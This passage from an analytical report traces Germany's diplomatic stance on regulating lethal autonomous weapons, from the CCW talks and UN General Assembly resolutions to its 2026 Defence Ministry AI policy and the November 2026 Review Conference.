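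The treaties may have influenced the United States without binding it. Apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, it has not used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in June 2022 it adopted most of the mine treaty's limits as its own policy, except on the Korean peninsula. Its last large-scale use of cluster munitions was in Iraq in 2003. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is due to the treaties, because the United States banned mine exports in 1992, before the mine treaty existed. The restraint also had limits, since the United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

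Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine since the invasion. Its conduct has also weakened the mine treaty, which Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty outside the CCW can therefore change what allies do, and perhaps what the United States does, but the precedents give little reason to expect it to restrain Russia.

The comparison with autonomous weapons is also imperfect. Mines and cluster munitions were old weapons with well-documented victims, and armed forces could give them up without losing much. Even Al-Dailami and colleagues, who wanted to ban autonomous weapons, conceded that there were no undisputed figures for deaths caused by them. Germany was also being asked to limit weapons it was still developing. Human Rights Watch attributed humanitarian treaties to a shared wish to reduce the harm a weapon causes, and governments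 feel that wish less strongly when most of the harm is still to come.

### The argument for staying

The 2020 Völkerrechtsblog post made the German case for patience. It argued that arms control depends on the states that have the weapons, and that a ban they did not join would affect their forces no more than a moral appeal. The post recommended "soft law", meaning non-binding rules such as political declarations. Governments accept such rules more readily because they can depart from them if circumstances change. The rules can also lead to a treaty later or become part of customary law. Germany was pursuing this approach in the GGE, as a mediator between supporters and opponents of a ban.

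The CCW's own mine protocol is the best evidence for this view. The 1996 version is much weaker than the Ottawa treaty, but it includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which are not bound by the Ottawa treaty. They accepted duties such as making anti-personnel mines detectable. However, reports of Russian booby traps in Ukraine in 2022 suggest that the protocol did not restrain Russian forces much.

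Russia could also have let the others negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons and then declined to join it. The advantage of the CCW is that a state may be more willing to accept a text it helped to write, but that advantage disappears when the state refuses to negotiate.

Germany's preference for soft law was a good reason to start with a declaration, but it did not in itself require Germany to stay in the CCW. A declaration there also needs consensus, which the chair's proposal for one had failed to get in December 2021. States that wanted non-binding rules could also adopt them elsewhere.

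Another reason to stay is expertise. The CCW brings together diplomats, military officers and lawyers, including those from states that oppose new rules. That helped in 2021, when, according to Article 36, delegations began to share a way of thinking about regulation and an idea of what an instrument could look like. But negotiators could take those ideas elsewhere, and officers and lawyers can attend talks anywhere. Talks outside the CCW would still lose the regular presence of American, Russian and Indian experts. The CCW is also less inclusive in practice than on paper. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues put actual attendance at the GGE at about eighty states.

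The two sides disagree mainly about what a treaty is for. A treaty meant to limit the arsenals of the strongest military powers needs their consent, which gives some reason to wait in the CCW. Negotiations can start without those powers if the aim is to set a standard that allies and manufacturers would be embarrassed to ignore. Germany accepted this second argument for mines and cluster munitions, but by the end of 2022 its government had not publicly explained why the argument did not apply to autonomous weapons.

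Germany could have joined a parallel process without leaving the CCW. States that had adopted the cluster munition treaty continued to attend CCW talks on a weaker protocol, which the United States supported. In 2011 about fifty states refused to accept that protocol because it would have permitted weapons that the treaty banned. They were able to block it because the CCW requires consensus, the same rule that had led them to move negotiations outside the CCW in 2006.

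### After the invasion of Ukraine

The GGE met again on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began. According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, Russia used the session to justify the war, Germany and many others condemned the war, and many delegates walked out during Russia's closing remarks. That month Stop Killer Robots declared an alternative process "now inevitable". A group of Latin American, African and Asian states also wanted other UN bodies involved.

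In her foreword to the disarmament report, Baerbock wrote that trust in Russia was at zero and that Germany could not count on Russian cooperation in arms control in the coming years. Any hope of progress, she wrote, would depend on strict verification and reciprocity. But the CCW could not adopt anything if Russia objected, and the Franco-German proposal, which included no inspections, fell well short of strict verification. Baerbock did not discuss autonomous weapons in the foreword, and the passage on them later in the report does not address either problem.

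The war also made Germany more interested in autonomous weapons. On 27 February Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion for the armed forces, and Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues expected projects such as FCAS to benefit. They advised the government to stay open to the military advantages of autonomy, such as speed, precision and the protection of soldiers. The invasion weakened the argument for staying in the CCW, but it also gave Germany more reason to be careful about what it signed elsewhere.

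Their own advice reflects both pressures. The three researchers worked on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an independent expert group that received money from the German Foreign Office, so their willingness to look beyond the CCW was significant. They considered it very likely that governments would declare the GGE a failure after its July session, and urged Germany to prepare in three places:

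- In NATO, Germany could seek common language with the United States, which preferred "human judgment" to "human control". The researchers suggested using both terms, as the Red Cross had done.
- In the EU, the members could settle their differences and try to set a standard that others would follow.
- In the General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, Germany should expect a debate and decide on what terms it would take part.

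They still held that any resolution would need the support of all the major powers to be credible and lasting. That would leave Russia with an informal veto in a forum that has no formal one, which would recreate much of the problem they were trying to escape. They also wrote, incorrectly, that dissenting states could block decisions in the First Committee because it normally acts unanimously. The committee can vote and often does, as it has on autonomous weapons since 2023.

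The prediction about July was too pessimistic. The GGE adopted a report and kept meeting, and even Austria continued to use it. A ministerial answer published by the Austrian parliament in May 2023 refers to Austrian statements in the First Committee and the CCW. It also refers to a working paper that Austria submitted to the GGE that March, which contained elements for binding rules and prohibitions.

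## Where Germany has taken the issue since, 2022 to November 2026

Since 2022 Germany has supported the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons while insisting that the rules belong in the CCW. Its choice of forum has hardly changed since the Sixth Review Conference, but by 2024 the government had come to support a legally binding protocol there.

### Autumn 2022

On 7 October 2022, in the General Assembly's First Committee, Germany (2022) called on the CCW parties to agree at their November meeting to let the GGE "intensify its work". It did not ask for negotiations, and the request was one sentence in a long speech about nuclear weapons, space and cyberattacks.

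The rest of the speech shows that Germany had no general objection to other forums. It chaired an Assembly working group on ammunition, welcomed another on threats in space, and supported a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which states had concluded outside the CCW under Ireland's leadership. Germany did not explain why autonomous weapons, unlike these subjects, had to be handled in the CCW.

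Austria presented a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the Assembly that same month. According to the Austrian Parliament, 70 states supported it. Germany appears to have been one of them.

At the November 2022 meeting in Geneva, Germany spoke in the general debate and then delivered a joint statement on the GGE's report. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists the nine states behind it as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Germany had ended the Review Conference a year earlier alongside Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, but this group was entirely European and included France. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland had made a separate joint statement in the general debate. The wording of the German-led statement is not known, so the change in partners only hints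 at its content. The parties gave the GGE ten days for 2023, the same as in 2022.

### Four resolutions

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has returned to the subject every year. Austria led the effort. The First Committee votes on each draft before the full Assembly does, and these were its results:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Germany |
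|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | In favour |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | In favour |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | In favour |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Probably in favour |

Press reports on the 2026 vote name the five states that opposed and one that abstained, China. Germany was not among the opponents, and it probably did not abstain, since it had voted in favour three times before.

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two, so until 2025 Germany could support the Assembly's work without opposing its main ally. Since then it has had to choose between the two, and in 2025 it voted with the majority.

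None of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations in New York, so voting for them did not commit Germany to leaving the CCW. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it called for consultations in New York, held in May 2025. Germany's part in the consultations is unclear, but in a November 2024 working paper for the CCW parties it had hoped they would "complement the work and contribute to progress of the GGE" (Germany, 2024).

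In the same paper, Germany welcomed the emphasis on the GGE's central role in that year's resolution. It thanked Austria and the other sponsors for accepting the position of "so many member states", presumably including Germany, on this role. It also called the large majority a strong signal that the international community wanted tangible results. Germany valued the Assembly as a way to put pressure on the CCW, and its thanks to Austria suggest that it had worked to limit the resolution to that purpose.

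### "Uniquely suited"

The 2024 working paper is also Germany's clearest statement of what the rules should contain. In it, Germany called for results based on "prohibitions and regulations", with an effective ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for weapons with autonomous functions. This is the two-tier approach that Germany and France proposed in 2021. Germany promised to pursue this approach in the CCW, which it considered "uniquely suited for this difficult endeavour".

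The paper gives no reason for that judgement. Germany took the need for consensus for granted when it argued that states had to build more agreement on definitions, humanitarian law and accountability because only this could lead to a result acceptable to everyone.

Germany was also confident about human control, where it saw "broad agreement on substance" whatever words each country preferred. It thought consensus possible despite "immense difficulties". Its general statement to the same meeting, dated the same day, 15 November 2024, gives less cause for optimism. In it, Germany (2024) condemned Russia for violations of international law in Ukraine and cited credible reports that Russia was using weapons contrary to its CCW obligations. Germany also regretted that Russia and a few other parties had blocked discussion of mines other than anti-personnel mines.

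Neither paper mentions a legally binding instrument, although the government had shifted its position and endorsed a binding CCW protocol in 2024. Fersen (2026) notes this endorsement in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, a critical commentary for a circle of Social Democrats concerned with peace policy. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German site netzpolitik.org, credits Germany with supporting binding rules since the debate began. That claim is hard to reconcile with the political declaration Germany proposed in 2018, or with its silence on legal form in 2021.

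### The government since 2025

The Bundesregierung's *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2024* (2025), which the outgoing government's Foreign Office sent to parliament on 30 April 2025, accused Russia of blocking almost all international disarmament efforts. The government considered progress unlikely as long as Russia, which could veto the protocol Germany wanted, subordinated arms control to its war aims.

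A coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats took over days later and has kept both the forum and the two-tier approach. In early 2026 the opposition party AfD asked about autonomous weapons, and the federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026). According to Fersen's account of the reply, the government distinguished weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wanted to ban only the fully autonomous ones. It also described AI-supported loitering munitions, which are expendable drones that circle over an area before they attack, as necessary for credible deterrence.

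The more important change came from the Defence Ministry, which put a policy on artificial intelligence into force on 9 April 2026. It kept the policy classified for four months, then released a public version. Fersen quotes its central point, that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction" (in translation). Under the policy, not every use of a weapon requires a person to intervene, and people may be less involved in air combat or at sea than in a city.

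None of this contradicts what Germany had proposed with France. For human judgement to be adequate, the ministry requires that people understand the system, validate its rules of engagement, review its legality, and fix its objective, target types, duration and area. The 2021 joint paper listed nearly the same conditions. The policy states openly that someone can control a weapon without approving each attack, which the earlier paper had implied. Fersen objects that whoever sets such limits decides which categories of target to attack, and no longer which individual person the weapon finds and kills.

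In 2022 researchers found that Germany still had no national position, perhaps because the Defence Ministry and the Foreign Office disagreed. The two ministries have now agreed on a very narrow definition of the weapons Germany wants to outlaw, which appears in a footnote in the policy. To meet it, a weapon must be intended primarily to apply lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own condition, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

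A weapon must meet all of these conditions to fall under the definition. Unsupervised drones that hunted tanks would fall outside it, because tanks are not persons. The drone that checks faces on a soldier's order would too, because the soldier has influenced the attack. Fersen asks which existing or planned device would qualify, and it is difficult to name one.

German specialists disagree about the policy. Frank Sauer and Vanessa Vohs, who had both written on the Geneva talks, praised the ministry in July 2026 for dropping the formula of a "human in the loop". Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist research group, found no clear restrictions in the policy. *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026) reports that on 5 December Ralf Stegner, of the governing Social Democrats, asked for clearer rules on the armed forces' use of autonomous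 weapons.

### What the experts brought to the Seventh Review Conference

The GGE had been working since 2024 under a three-year mandate to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. In early September 2026, after a night of negotiations, it adopted its report by consensus, with no objection from Germany.

The elements resemble the regulatory half of the Franco-German proposal. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, lists limits on target types, duration and area, a responsible chain of human command, and the ability to switch a weapon off where feasible. States must also guard against biased data and operators trusting machines too much.

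The ICRC told the conference that the group had failed to agree on the content of bans and restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. The group dropped a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons even though it had wide support. Rohrbach reports that American and Russian delegates also attacked wording that had seemed settled for years. The group deleted references to ethics and human rights, along with a requirement that a person check AI-generated targets.

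The result was poor for Germany, which had been confident of a consensus on human control, but it was not a complete failure. The group's description of autonomous weapons covers systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and excludes cases where a person chooses the specific target and the time of attack. This is far broader than the description in the German footnote. Germany can accept both because it wants to regulate the broad class and ban only the narrow one, but so far the CCW has offered only regulation.

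### The proposals of autumn 2026

When the conference opened on 16 November, it had several proposals for the next mandate before it, two of which set a deadline for a protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, had circulated his draft on 23 October. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), it provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

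Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move faster, and proposed twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating, without another round of discussion. All of them except Panama had signed the closing statement of the 2021 conference with Germany, but Germany did not join them in this proposal.

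The United States wanted a non-binding document. In its working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also saw no proof that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits. It proposed ten days of meetings a year, a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. German commentators had made some similar arguments for "soft law" in 2020, but the German government had since come to support a binding protocol.

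Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, up from 68 in December 2021. Germany is probably among the 98 because it endorsed a protocol, but supporting a binding instrument does not show which timetable it preferred.

It is not known what Germany said at the conference or which draft it favoured. On the opening day, Fersen (2026), citing the newspaper Tagesspiegel, wrote in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* that Germany and France still backed their two-tier model, which would ban only weapons "completely outside human control". Judging by Germany's other positions, Schialer's draft would have suited it, because the draft named a protocol as the goal, kept the work in the CCW and allowed a year longer than the seven states did. There is no record that Germany endorsed the draft.

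Ten days before the 2026 conference, the Bundestag research service's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) called a binding protocol rather unlikely because the United States and Russia rejected it, but still described the CCW as the framework for negotiating rules.

### The outcome

The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a protocol. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), citing Swissinfo, reports that nearly 100 countries had spoken for negotiations on a binding ban and that the United States was among those that opposed a mandate for them. The parties instead told the GGE to draft an instrument over the next two years.

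| | Mandate of December 2021 | Mandate of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures | Draft an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it |
| Deadline | None for a text; the mandate covered 2022 | Report to the parties in 2028 |
| Meeting days | 10 in 2022 | 10 a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| Legal form | Open | Open; the GGE is to recommend a form, possibly a binding protocol |

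The group's task has changed the most. In 2021 it could fulfil its mandate by discussing what delegations submitted. It now has to produce a text and consider whether humanitarian law needs codifying and developing. Its report also has to address the question of a binding protocol, which the earlier mandate allowed the group to avoid.

The parties also accepted an ambiguity about legal force much like the one in the Belgian chair's failed draft of November 2021, although the new mandate does not contain the word "negotiate".

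The number of meeting days has not changed. The United States wanted more than ten in 2021 but proposed ten in 2026.

Reactions depended on what people had hoped for. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, spoke of "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026) reported that the talks had produced only a minimal consensus. Both views are defensible, since the group is closer to a finished text than in 2021, but the objection to a treaty is as strong as before and the United States now states it more openly.

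At the conference, the parties also failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped the opening part of the final declaration and could not formally review how the convention was working. The final document does not name the states that objected, according to 日本時事新聞. In 2021 Germany and its EU partners had put great weight on keeping the convention in working order, partly by settling for what consensus allowed, but five years of this approach have not achieved that goal.

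### 163 votes in New York and one objection in Geneva

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference, the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that urged the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for these weapons, as Løvold quotes it. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

The First Committee decides by a majority of those voting yes or no, so abstentions do not count. With 168 such votes cast, the resolution needed 85 in favour to pass. To defeat it, the five opponents would have had to persuade 79 supporters to vote no.

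The same split in opinion produces the opposite result in the CCW, where by practice a single party's objection can stop a decision. North Korea is not a party to the convention, but the other four opponents (Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States) are, and any one of them could have blocked a negotiating mandate alone.

The majority in New York was also less united than it looked. The resolution referred to "an instrument" without saying it should be legally binding, so a government that wanted a voluntary code could support it. This helps explain why 163 states voted for it when the campaign could count only 98 in favour of a binding instrument. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the campaign was counting at a meeting of a treaty with 128 parties and the UN has 193 members.

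The vote also did not oblige the CCW to act. The Assembly could have used its majority to open its own treaty talks, as it had done for nuclear weapons, but it addressed its request to the CCW, where the opponents had a veto. This matched the division of labour Germany had praised in 2024, in which the Assembly in New York would apply pressure and the CCW in Geneva would write the rules. In November the pressure was not enough to overcome the objections.

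The GGE is due to begin drafting on 1 March 2027. It must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, including any recommendation that the instrument become a binding protocol, so a state that opposes a protocol can block the recommendation before the parties discuss it.
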